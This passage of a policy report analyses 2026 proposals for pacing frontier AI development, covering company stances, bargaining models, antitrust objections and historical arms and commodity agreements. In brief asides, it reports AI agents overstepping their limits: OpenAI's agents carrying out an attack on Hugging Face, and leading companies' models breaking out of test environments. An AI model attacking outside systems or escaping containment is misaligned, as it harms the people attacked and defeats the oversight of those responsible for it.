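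Some observers concluded that Meta's refusal had ended any hope of a slowdown. Forlini describes a "weakest link" problem, in which a slowdown is only as effective as its least willing participant, and quotes an X user who wrote that "one defection breaks the entire strategy". Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next training run by at least six weeks doesn't quite support this, since Meta was still refusing to coordinate. But six weeks is short, and the argument may well hold for a longer delay.

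### Musk's two endorsements

Musk has supported a slowdown twice while running a company that was behind.

Grech (2026) recalls in *Dario Is Right* that Elon Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. The letter asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk was founding his own AI company, xAI, at the time.

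This letter, usually called the "pause letter", proposed something closer to a temporary ceiling at the leader's level. OpenAI would have had to stop, while a company with no model yet could have kept working until it matched GPT-4. A newcomer like xAI probably couldn't have caught up in six months, but the ceiling would hardly have restricted it. Musk's signature therefore fits the prediction that followers prefer ceilings, but it doesn't show that this was his motive, since many people with no AI company also signed.

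By August 2026, xAI was a large company trying to catch up. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers. Around that time, Musk reportedly told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind", unlike Tesla and SpaceX, and that he was not used to losing (Pearl, 2026, *Not ‘Used to Losing’*). The account comes from The Information, which cited five anonymous insiders. In August, Musk also argued that his company had to build powerful AI before others did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, could not make sense of his reason.

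Four weeks after the Cursor purchase, Musk answered Amodei's essay with "Dario is right". Brewster (2026), in *'Dario is right'*, counted him as one of three chief executives backing a slowdown. But Musk's commitment was much weaker than the other two, because he made no promises, while Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

President Trump attacked the idea of pacing two days later. Grech writes that by 17 September neither Musk nor Altman had defended it. That claim may be unreliable, because ABC News had just quoted Altman arguing that the benefits of pacing would outweigh its drawbacks. Musk's company did sign the White House accord at the end of the month, but the accord sets no limit on speed.

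Musk signed a call for restraint in 2023, although Axios wrote that he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls. Axios may be right about the calls of June and July 2026.

Musk also has a financial interest in the leader, Anthropic. According to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), Anthropic pays SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for computing power. Musk therefore gains from Anthropic's growth even when his own models lose customers to it. A slowdown that left this contract in place would cost him less than it would cost a follower with no such income.

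### Chinese and open-weight developers

Chinese developers trail the American leaders by several months, and many of them publish open-weight models. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) described them in June as using larger models, low costs and eager investors to try to narrow the gap.

The clearest statement from a Chinese developer came in July, two months before Amodei's essay. In an internal memo, Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (listed in the rankings as Z.AI), wrote that frontier AI should stay open to everyone and that safety comes from participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. Zhipu had already released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download and sell. Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, points out that Chinese officials were considering the opposite policy of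 limiting foreign access to the country's best open models.

Tang's memo concerns who may use AI, not how fast companies should develop it. A developer could support open access and still accept limits on the pace of development. But openness would make some kinds of restraint harder to enforce, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

The sharpest Chinese responses to the September essay came from officials and analysts. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Beijing also compared the plan to a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

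In Global Times, a state-run newspaper, the researcher Zhang Xiaorong accused the leading companies of trying to turn short-term technical leads into lasting barriers. Liu Dian of Fudan University predicted that stricter testing and audits would "slow competitors more than the leaders themselves". Followers usually make this objection to a freeze, but here it is applied to safety rules. The article quotes no AI developer, and a state newspaper has its own reasons to choose such critics.

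In his essay, Amodei also asked the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. From a Chinese company's point of view, the proposal combined shared restraint with measures designed to keep China behind. Rejecting the whole proposal is therefore weak evidence of how Chinese developers would respond to a freeze that treated everyone alike.

The debate resumed after Amodei and Altman published their November proposals. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI, said that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, with strict safety rules like those in civil aviation. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) describes the event as a rejection of the American proposals.

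Gao made one exception for systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives, which he would restrict. This overlaps with Amodei's wish to prevent AI from improving itself without human control, so the two sides may be closer on a narrow rule about dangerous systems than on a general limit on the speed of AI development. However, the speakers were advisers and academics and may not have been speaking for any company.

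At least one prominent person in the Chinese industry has argued for more caution. Zhang Hongjiang, a computer scientist who now invests in start-ups, said in September that developers should put more effort into testing whether models are reliable and secure than into making them more capable, according to Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says*.

The companies' conduct offers some further evidence. *Chinese tech firms deepen open source push amid AI pacing debate* (Jing, 2026) reported three days after Amodei's essay that Chinese tech companies were pressing ahead with open-source tools and large-scale deployment. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) noted that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October. DeepSeek would have less use for so much money if it expected to stop training soon.

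Some Chinese companies have slowed down anyway. In November, Tencent said its next model would be late and development would slow. An analyst at Counterpoint Research blamed American limits on chip exports, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten*. If such limits make Chinese developers fall further behind, a freeze could start to appeal to them because it would stop the gap from growing. It is not known whether any of them sees it that way, or what Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba would accept in return for slowing down.

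### Which answers fit the prediction

The table uses Artificial Analysis' ranking of 4 September 2026 unless it says otherwise.

| Company and date | Rank | Restraint at issue | Answer | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, March 2023 | Newcomer | Six-month halt above GPT-4's level | Yes | The letter cited risks to society |
| Z.AI (Zhipu), July 2026 | Sixth in September | Barriers to access | No | Safety comes from openness |
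| Meta, September 2026 | Third | Coordinated pacing | No | Each company can delay alone, and customers and liability reward safety |
| SpaceXAI, September 2026 | Fourth | Coordinated pacing | Yes | None beyond agreeing with Amodei |
| Moonshot, September 2026 | Fifth | Coordinated pacing | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta, October 2026 | At the frontier, by its own account | Coordinated pacing | No | Opposed to coordination, as before |

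Meta's September refusal fits the prediction best, because the company was behind, had money to spend and expected to catch up, and the rule might have held it back. Its October refusal fits only if the prediction depends on whether a company is gaining or losing ground, rather than on its rank at the time.

As the theory predicts, Musk signed in 2023 in support of a ceiling that would have stopped the leader but not his own company. His 2026 endorsement goes against the prediction, but the plan he endorsed didn't specify a speed, and he made no promise of his own. If SpaceXAI had delayed a model, that would be stronger evidence against the theory.

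Google fits the theory less well. It ranked seventh when Demis Hassabis said Amodei's essay pointed in the right direction, and it took first place less than seven weeks later. Google would have missed out on more places in the ranking than Meta under a freeze in September, yet Hassabis was the one who expressed support.

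## Whether position, belief or self-interest explains the companies' stances

Google's and Meta's rankings in September 2026 do not explain Google's support for pacing and Meta's refusal. The two companies' leaders may disagree about how dangerous AI is. Many critics instead argue that the leading companies want safety rules because the rules would burden their rivals.

If position explains what companies support, a leader should want a freeze and oppose thresholds that it would reach first. A follower should oppose a freeze and support those thresholds, and the two should swap stances if the follower takes the lead.

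If belief explains the companies' stances, a company worried about the dangers of AI should accept restraint even if it lowers the company's rank, and its view should stay the same when the rankings change. People who agree about the dangers should also tend to agree about restraint, whichever company employs them.

If leading companies mainly want to burden their rivals, we would expect them to favour expensive requirements that they already meet and to ask lawmakers to impose these on everyone else. We would also expect them to avoid measures that slow only themselves.

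### What people at the companies say about the danger

Estimates of the danger vary enormously, even among people who have worked for the same company. The table combines statements from earlier sections with several collected in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026).

| Person | Company | Date of statement | View |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Left OpenAI in 2021 | After leaving | Even odds of doom soon after AI reaches human level |
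| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google in 2023 | 2023 or later | 10 to 50 percent chance that AI destroys humanity |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI in 2024 | By October 2026 | About 80 percent chance that AI kills everyone |
| Leo Gao | OpenAI | July 2026 | Survival depends on a coordinated slowdown |
| Jacob Coxon | Left Anthropic in September 2026 | September 2026 | The industry is "gambling with our lives" |
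| Sam Altman | OpenAI | September 2026 | Pacing is well worth its cost |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | September 2026 | Each company can train its models safely by itself |
| Yann LeCun | Runs his own AI company | By October 2026 | Not worried |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | November 2026 | The right choices can make the risks "very small" |

These views are hard to compare because Christiano's figure applies once AI has reached human level, while Amodei's view depends on developers making good choices. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. Someone who thinks the danger is large but avoidable could give a high or a low number, depending on how careful they expect companies to be.

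The highest figures come from people who have left. The most worried employees have the most reason to leave, so former employees are probably more worried than those who stayed. But current employees may say less than they believe. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to promise not to criticise it, although Alexander writes that this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

Executives' statements are even weaker evidence, because investors, customers, recruits and politicians are also listening. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. That motive would apply to every large AI company, whatever its rank or beliefs. Berkowitz quotes Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsing Amodei's essay,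 but the quotes contain no estimate of the danger, so they are consistent with almost any belief about it.

### How disagreement about danger changes a deal

In the earlier example, if a race didn't end in disaster, the leader had a 70 percent chance of winning and the follower had a 30 percent chance. Both companies put the risk of disaster at 20 percent with racing and 5 percent with restraint. The next table shows what happens if one or both of them think the risk is 5 percent either way.

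| Who thinks racing is riskier | Leader's share that both would accept |
|---|---|
| Both companies | 59 to 75 percent |
| Only the leader | 59 to 70 percent |
| Only the follower | 70 to 75 percent |
| Neither | Exactly 70 percent |

A company that sees no extra danger in racing won't accept a smaller chance of winning than the race would give it. A worried company will give up some of its chance in return for safety, and the leader has more to give up. So the range of deals both would accept shrinks by about 5 percentage points if the follower is unworried, and by about 11 if the leader is.

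A follower might think restraint is more dangerous than a race, perhaps because it could leave too much power with a few companies. If the follower puts the risk at 10 percent under restraint and 5 percent in a race, it needs a share of about 32 percent to accept restraint. The two companies could still agree on any share from 59 to 68 percent for the leader.

Disagreement about who would win is a bigger obstacle to a deal. If both companies accept the original risks but the follower believes it has an even chance of winning, it needs 42 percent while the leader still needs 59. Those add up to more than 100, so no terms suit both. A deal becomes impossible once the companies' estimates of their own chances add up to more than about 119 percent. A company like Meta that expects to catch up might therefore refuse restraint even if it were as worried about the risks as the leader.

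This makes it hard to infer a company's beliefs from its answer. A leader that saw no extra danger in racing would still welcome the freeze in the example, because the freeze raises its chance of winning from 70 to 85 percent. The follower would refuse that freeze unless it put the risk of racing above about 53 percent, so a refusal doesn't show that it is unconcerned about the danger.

A company's answer is better evidence of its beliefs when it differs from what the company's rank would predict. If the leader accepted a ceiling that gave each company an even chance, it would have to believe the risk of racing was above about 32 percent, unless it had another reason to agree.

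### How safety rules could burden rivals

The economic theory behind the critics' charge comes from *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983). A firm that wants to weaken its competitors can cut its prices until they give up, but it loses money in the meantime and may never earn it back. Salop and Scheffman point out that the firm can instead raise its competitors' costs. Rivals with higher costs soon produce less, so the firm can raise its price or take more of the market straight away. It gains even if none of them closes, and it doesn't need more money than they have.

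Suppose a leading firm sells 60 units and many small firms together sell 40. A new safety rule adds 3 to the small firms' cost per unit but only 1 to the leader's. If customers buy the same amount at any price, the market price rises by 3. The leader makes an extra 2 on each unit, or 120 in total, although the rule raised its costs.

The leader gains less if customers buy less when prices rise. If their purchases respond to price as strongly as the small firms' output does, the price rises by only 1.5 and the leader gains 30. If purchases respond twice as strongly, the price rises by 1 and the leader gains nothing, at least while it keeps selling the same amount.

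Salop and Scheffman mention mandatory product standards as a possible way for a firm to disadvantage its rivals, because a standard may exclude them at almost no cost to the firm that wants it. They also cite an industry-wide wage agreement that hurt small firms more than large ones, because the small firms relied on labour while the large ones had more machinery. Even a rule that costs every firm the same can raise the industry's profits if newcomers can't easily enter and customers are slow to cut back.

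Audits work somewhat differently, because much of their cost doesn't depend on how much a company sells. Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals fixed costs* notes that the traditional theory concerns costs that rise with output. A fixed cost gives a small firm no reason to raise its price, but it may drive the firm out of business or persuade a newcomer not to start. An audit that costs $50 million a year would take half the revenue of a company that brings in $100 million a year, but only 0.5 percent for one that brings in $10 billion.

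Salop and Scheffman's list of ways to raise rivals' costs also includes research races. Each new model from the leader already forces other AI companies to spend heavily to keep up. A leader that wanted to raise its rivals' costs could therefore keep racing, so calling for a slowdown isn't an obvious way to raise them.

### The accusations of 2026 and the replies

David Sacks made the charge in the same September post in which he dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down by themselves. Sacks chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers and was the White House's AI adviser until March. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also objected to an approval process that would override product liability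 and questioned whether the evaluator METR was independent of Anthropic.

The columnist Erick Erickson developed the argument in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). Regulatory capture means an industry gains control of the officials meant to regulate it. Erickson thinks the strongest evidence is Amodei's remark that it would help, for antitrust reasons, if the government mediated or at least enabled talks between the companies. But a company with honest motives would need to ask for the same thing, since competitors who privately agree to slow down risk breaking the law.

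Erickson also argues that start-ups can't afford audits that a large company could easily pay for. He names Meta as the competitor with the most to lose, but writes that Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year and that Anthropic had never had a profitable year. Meta could easily afford an audit, so a rule restricting the release of open models might affect it more.

He complained that Amodei's essay left out product liability, which would cost Anthropic more as its products did more. Mowshowitz quotes a passage from Amodei's November essay that keeps liability alongside the new rules, because Amodei thinks neither is enough alone. The rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would pay nothing, but a start-up about to reach the frontier would face the cost just as it became a serious rival.

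Investors in start-ups were making a similar case before September. *The Fight Over Open Source AI* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) discusses the push to restrict open models and the danger that a few companies will dominate AI. Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that open models are critical for security, innovation and competition.

Andreessen Horowitz's *The Precautionary Empire* compares AI safety campaigns to an alliance of "baptists and bootleggers". The phrase refers to American bans on alcohol sales, which pleased both religious opponents of drinking and the smugglers who profited from the bans. The comparison can hold even if some people who warn about AI are sincere. But Andreessen Horowitz also has an interest in the outcome, because it invests in companies that may have to compete with the leading AI companies.

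Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale has invested in Anthropic, but he warned that the safety rules Anthropic and OpenAI support could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). An oligopoly would presumably make his Anthropic shares more valuable, so self-interest is a less convincing explanation of his criticism.

The writer Cory Doctorow argues in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026) that all the large AI companies, including the leader, want relief from competition. He says customers can switch chatbots at almost no cost, so each company has to start building a better model as soon as it finishes one and can never recover what it spent. A pact to stop competing would solve this, but it would be illegal and would leave the market to Chinese open-weight models. He thinks fear of superintelligence could persuade the government to permit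 the pact and ban the Chinese models.

Doctorow repeated the argument two days later in a newspaper column, *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products* (2026). As evidence that technology companies like to collude, he cites a secret agreement in which several of them promised not to hire away one another's engineers.

Doctorow's theory could explain why Anthropic and OpenAI, which depend on selling AI, want to slow down while Meta, which makes its money from advertising, does not. But Google makes most of its money from advertising too, and Hassabis supported pacing. Doctorow also treats the danger as a story the companies invented, which is hard to reconcile with the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face. Amodei's five principles don't include a ban on Chinese models, although he wants to keep powerful chips from Chinese AI companies.

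EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* adds that a pause would let companies recover some of their spending and would be a convenient excuse if progress stalled. Progress didn't stall that autumn, as Anthropic and Google both had models by November that scored higher than any they had in September.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of his plan benefits Anthropic. The proposed law would make rivals adopt tests that Anthropic already uses. Karpf also doubts that evaluators who work inside a company can stay independent. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the employees working nearby will eventually apply for a job at the company.

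Banks also have supervisors on their premises, but Karpf argues that this works only because the government requires it. Amodei wants the government to require evaluators too, though a legal requirement doesn't by itself determine who pays them or where they work next.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Sacks' dare to the companies to slow down by themselves is a rough test of their motives. Anthropic's six-week delay in November partly passes it, because a company that wanted only to burden its rivals would have no reason to hold back its own next model. However, Amodei announced the delay in the same essay as his plan for legislation, and a company could reasonably accept six weeks' delay in exchange for a law that binds competitors for years. Mowshowitz finds Anthropic's wider record mixed, since the company only sometimes does the right thing when that goes against its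 own interests.

Karpf suggests a different test when he writes that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic went ahead, while OpenAI put off its listing. Berkowitz reports that Altman said OpenAI had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. Yet Karpf trusts Amodei's sincerity and not Altman's. Companies also postpone listings for financial reasons, so neither decision is strong evidence of belief.

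The July petition is better evidence that a company's position doesn't fully explain its stance, because staff of both leading and lagging companies signed the same text. But signing required little sacrifice from them, and the text set no speed for AI development.

Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares when he resigned from Anthropic, according to Alexander. The Patriot Post stresses that he had worked there for no more than four months and had once accepted a scholarship from a foundation tied to an Anthropic investor. Neither fact gives much reason to doubt his sincerity, but outsiders can't infer from it what Anthropic's leaders believe.

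Alexander also points to people with no stake in the companies. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. So the companies are unlikely to have invented the danger to help their business. But the survey doesn't show why a company prefers one kind of rule to another, and a company that sincerely fears AI can still propose rules that serve its own interests.

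Amodei's early record is stronger evidence for belief. He took part in a long debate about the risk from superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in the technology industry. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared companies would neglect safety in an arms race and hoped they could learn to cooperate. Anthropic didn't yet exist, so its rank can't explain his interest in coordination.

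OpenAI's executives disagreed about this at the time. Page Hedley, whom Amodei had hired as an adviser, presented a plan for a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body. In Hedley's account, which Alexander takes from the New Yorker, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Amodei and Brockman worked for the same company, so the company's position can't explain their disagreement.

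In November 2026, Brockman and Altman jointly proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become. OpenAI is now close to the front, so its position could explain why Brockman supports restraint. Nine years of progress or the attack by his own company's agents could explain it equally well.

A more decisive test would be whether a leading company supports a threshold set at a stated level just above its own best model, with no special treatment for its own safety methods. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has named a level.

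### Why belief and position are hard to separate

A company's position can change its beliefs without anyone being dishonest. Leaders build the most capable systems, so they are likely to see the most alarming behaviour first. A follower whose models have never broken out of a test environment has less first-hand reason to worry. Leaders would therefore tend to be more worried even if nobody there thought about commercial advantage.

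Motivated reasoning could produce the same pattern. People tend to examine evidence less strictly when it supports a conclusion they want, and they usually don't notice themselves doing it. An executive could sincerely conclude that the rule that suits the company is also the safest. Karpf similarly writes that good intentions are "easily warped in utterly predictable ways".

Self-interest may have shaped Amodei's belief that his "Race to the Top" works best from first place. He concedes that the strategy also works from behind, though less well, and Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore has less reason to race for first. Followers are also tempted to believe what suits them. Zuckerberg's confidence that each company can keep its own models safe, for example, suits a company that wants to catch up.

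People's worries about AI also affect where they choose to work. According to ABC News, Anthropic has presented itself as the more safety-minded company since its founders left OpenAI to start it in 2021. Amodei says many recruits joined because they had heard about one of its responsible practices. Anthropic's employees were therefore probably more worried about AI than most people long before the company led the rankings. Some recruits may exaggerate their concern, though, because candidates have to show that they fit the company's culture, as Mowshowitz notes.

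Employees' beliefs can affect profits too. If many of a company's best researchers would leave rather than rush a dangerous model, a chief executive who cared only about money would sometimes delay it. So a delay at Anthropic might reflect its employees' fears, its leaders' fears or the cost of replacing people, and outsiders couldn't tell which from the timing alone.

Chief executives' beliefs also partly reflect who chooses to run an AI company. Someone who thinks nobody can build advanced AI safely is unlikely to run a company that builds it. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it reached that conclusion. A company still at the frontier has either not reached it or not acted on it.

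## Agreements that unequal parties have accepted

Parties with different motives and beliefs can still reach an agreement if each prefers the terms to a race. Governments have done this several times by giving strong and weak parties different terms. Five naval powers agreed on fixed ratios of battleships in 1922, oil exporters have set production quotas since 1982, and a 1987 treaty on the ozone layer gave poorer countries later deadlines and, soon afterwards, funding. The ozone treaty has worked best of the three. AI companies could adapt some of its terms, but antitrust law makes it risky to do so without a government's involvement.

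### A fixed ratio of battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building more warships than they could comfortably afford. The navy took about a third of Japan's national budget. In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, five countries capped the total weight of their capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The ratio for the three largest navies was 5:5:3. With a few exceptions, the five countries also agreed not to start building any capital ships for ten years.

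Britain and the United States kept the largest fleets, equal in tonnage and each two-thirds larger than Japan's. Japan got a limit on the American fleet, which could otherwise have grown much faster than its own. It also kept the new battleship *Mutsu*, which the Americans had wanted it to scrap. The three countries promised not to build new fortifications on most of their Pacific islands. Without stronger bases in Guam and the Philippines, the American fleet would have struggled to fight near Japan.

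Japan had asked for 70 percent of American tonnage. American codebreakers reading its diplomats' telegrams learned that Japan would settle for 60 percent if it had to, so the American negotiators held out for that figure. A follower in AI would be in a similarly weak position if the leader knew how soon it would run out of money.

The treaty didn't provide for inspectors. Each country told the others when it started a capital ship and how large the ship would be, and a battleship takes years to build in a shipyard that foreigners can watch. Cheating was easier with smaller ships. Japan and Italy both built cruisers well above the 10,000-ton limit. The treaty also didn't limit the number of cruisers, so countries competed to build those instead. A conference in Geneva failed to fix this in 1927. Another in London in 1930 extended the limits and gave Japan better terms, including about 70 percent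 of the American destroyer tonnage and equal submarine tonnage.

These concessions didn't satisfy the Fleet Faction, a group of Japanese officers who wanted parity. A rival group, the Treaty Faction, supported the limits. The Fleet Faction prevailed, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty. The limits expired at the end of 1936.

The naval ratio had probably given Japan more than an arms race would have. In 1940, the United States Congress authorised an expansion of the American fleet by about 70 percent, which Japan could not match. So a follower can come to reject a deal that serves it well, especially after years under terms that give it inferior status.

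### Oil quotas and disputed baselines

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) first limited its members' total production in 1982 and divided the total into national quotas. Members have never agreed on a permanent formula for the quotas. They have argued for basing them on reserves, production capacity, past output, population and financial need, and a country naturally prefers the measure that would give it the largest quota.

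Between 1984 and 1990, several OPEC members raised their reported reserves by a total of roughly 300 billion barrels, with few large discoveries to explain the change. The United Arab Emirates nearly tripled its figure. Some of these countries may have been correcting low estimates by the Western companies that had once run their oil fields. But they also had reason to think larger reserves would win them larger quotas.

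Saudi Arabia, OPEC's largest producer, kept the biggest share of output and a large amount of spare capacity. It cut its output from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to under 4 million in 1985, while other members exceeded their quotas. It then stopped restricting output, and the oil price fell by more than half within months. Cartel theory predicts this kind of punishment from a large firm with spare capacity, and the punishment hurt Saudi Arabia too.

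OPEC's smaller producers got a higher oil price than open competition would have given them, and some won special terms. Iraq refused for years to accept a lower quota than Iran's, and in 1988 OPEC gave the two countries equal quotas. OPEC has also exempted members from quotas when war or sanctions hurt their production.

OPEC checks compliance by averaging estimates from trade publications and consultants, because members have an incentive to report less than they produce. It can't fine countries that produce too much. In recent years, those countries have had to promise extra cuts later, and they have often been slow to make them.

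Quotas based on past output cause disputes when members' capacity changes at different rates. In July 2021, the United Arab Emirates blocked a deal because its baseline, about 3.2 million barrels a day, dated from 2018 and excluded the capacity it had added since. The other countries raised the baseline to 3.5 million. Angola, whose oil fields were declining, left OPEC at the start of 2024 after rejecting a reduced quota.

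### Later deadlines and a fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries used most of these chemicals. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of them per person a year could delay each required cut by ten years.

China and India at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol because they wanted cheap refrigeration and expected substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals to cost more. In 1990, the treaty's members created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. It had $160 million for its first three years and would get another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund.

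The leading CFC producers lost that market but had a good chance of selling the replacements. The American company DuPont, the largest CFC maker, came out in favour of international limits in 1986. It had worked on substitutes, so it may have supported limits for commercial advantage as well as out of concern about the ozone layer.

Members of the Montreal Protocol report their production and trade of ozone-depleting chemicals every year, and they restrict trade in these chemicals with non-members. Scientists can also measure the chemicals in the air, which makes large-scale cheating hard to hide. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. A year later they traced 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

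China has since become the largest producer of the controlled chemicals, yet it still counts as a developing country under the treaty. The members dealt with such changes partly by revising the timetable. They can speed up existing cuts by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both rich and poor countries, and the new schedule binds everyone without further ratification. When they added a new group of chemicals in 2016, they gave most developing countries until 2024 to stop increasing their use and the rest until 2028.

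The world has phased out almost 99 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the Montreal Protocol covers. But success was easier than it would be in AI, because industry found affordable substitutes and no country expected to dominate the others by making more CFCs.

### Which terms would suit AI companies

Capability scores are a poor basis for a fixed ratio between companies, because the ratio depends on how the test is scored. If two models score 100 and 60, their ratio is 5:3, but adding 100 points to every score would make it 5:4 without any change in the models. Computing power is easier to count, so the closest equivalent of the naval treaty would let the leader use, say, 500,000 chips of a standard type and the follower 300,000. But companies would then compete on whatever the agreement left out, as the navies did with cruisers. For example, a follower with better algorithms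 could overtake a leader with more chips.

Any baseline would also give companies a reason to distort it. If shares depended on how many chips each company owned on a certain date, companies would rush to buy chips before then. If followers got better terms than the leader, a company could keep its best model secret to count as a follower.

A grace period is simpler because it needs only a date on which each company must stop. In the first invented example, the follower starts 12 points behind and gains 2.5 points a month. Suppose the leader freezes at once and the follower freezes some months later. The follower would overtake the leader if it had more than 4.8 months. Suppose also that the leader's chance of winning falls evenly as the gap closes, from 85 percent at 12 points to 50 percent at zero. With the risks and payoffs of the second example, both companies would accept a grace period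 of between 1.4 and 3.6 months. The follower would rather race than accept a shorter one, and the leader would rather race than accept a longer one.

The opportunity for such an agreement is narrow, and it depends on knowing which company is ahead. The Montreal Protocol didn't name the countries that could delay compliance, but identified them by how much of the ozone-depleting chemicals they consumed. An AI agreement could use a similar test, but the lead might change hands while the agreement was being drafted.

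Payments can narrow the gap between what a follower gains from a freeze and what it would need to accept one. The ozone fund pays for particular projects, such as converting a factory. This reduces the risk, described in models of AI races, that a follower takes a lump sum and keeps racing. In AI, a fund could pay for safety testing and protection against theft, or for access to the leader's safety methods. But the follower's main loss would come from not training a model, and that loss would be much harder to calculate.

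An AI agreement would have to allow much faster revision than the earlier agreements did. The naval treaty required two years' notice of withdrawal, which is far longer than recent leads in AI have lasted, so an AI agreement would probably need a review every few months. A voting rule like Montreal's, with separate majorities of leaders and followers, would stop either group from rewriting the terms alone.

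### Why companies can't simply sign such terms

Governments made all of these agreements, and they have legal protections that companies lack. An American machinists' union sued OPEC for price fixing in 1978. The trial court dismissed the case because foreign states have immunity, and the appeals court upheld the dismissal because it did not want to judge foreign governments' official acts.

An agreement between AI companies would have to comply with Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, which bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing benefits to competition against harms. They treat some kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se", whatever their justification. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a coordinated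 pause could be illegal per se, because it is in form an agreement among competitors to limit output.

Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In a case Felstead cites, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would make engineering work dangerous. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still have to weigh the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

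The terms that help unequal parties agree may carry the most antitrust risk. A ratio divides output between competitors, and a payment for holding back looks even worse. In a 1990 Supreme Court case, one provider of bar exam courses had agreed to stay out of Georgia, and the other paid it $100 per student plus 40 percent of revenue above $350 a student. The Court held that the agreement was unlawful on its face. A leader that paid a follower to stop training would have a better reason, but the deal would have much the same structure.

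Felstead compares the versions of the pausing scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023. A developer that pauses by itself runs little legal risk because it has agreed to nothing. A formal pact among developers carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a single auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. The commitments, notices and penalties that make a pact effective also help prove that an agreement exists. This is a particular problem for unequal companies, which seem to need explicit terms more than equal ones do.

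The law on damages also puts a small follower at more risk than a leader. Each company that takes part in an illegal agreement is liable for all the damages, which are tripled, and can't make the others contribute. If four companies caused $1 billion of harm, the plaintiffs could collect $3 billion from any one of them, and a small follower might not survive that.

### The suit over the September statements

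On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their models (Levine 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They want triple damages and an order against the alleged agreement, on behalf of all paying subscribers.

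*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports and have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also cite a working group of company representatives that they say has met regularly since July. In another statement they cite, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

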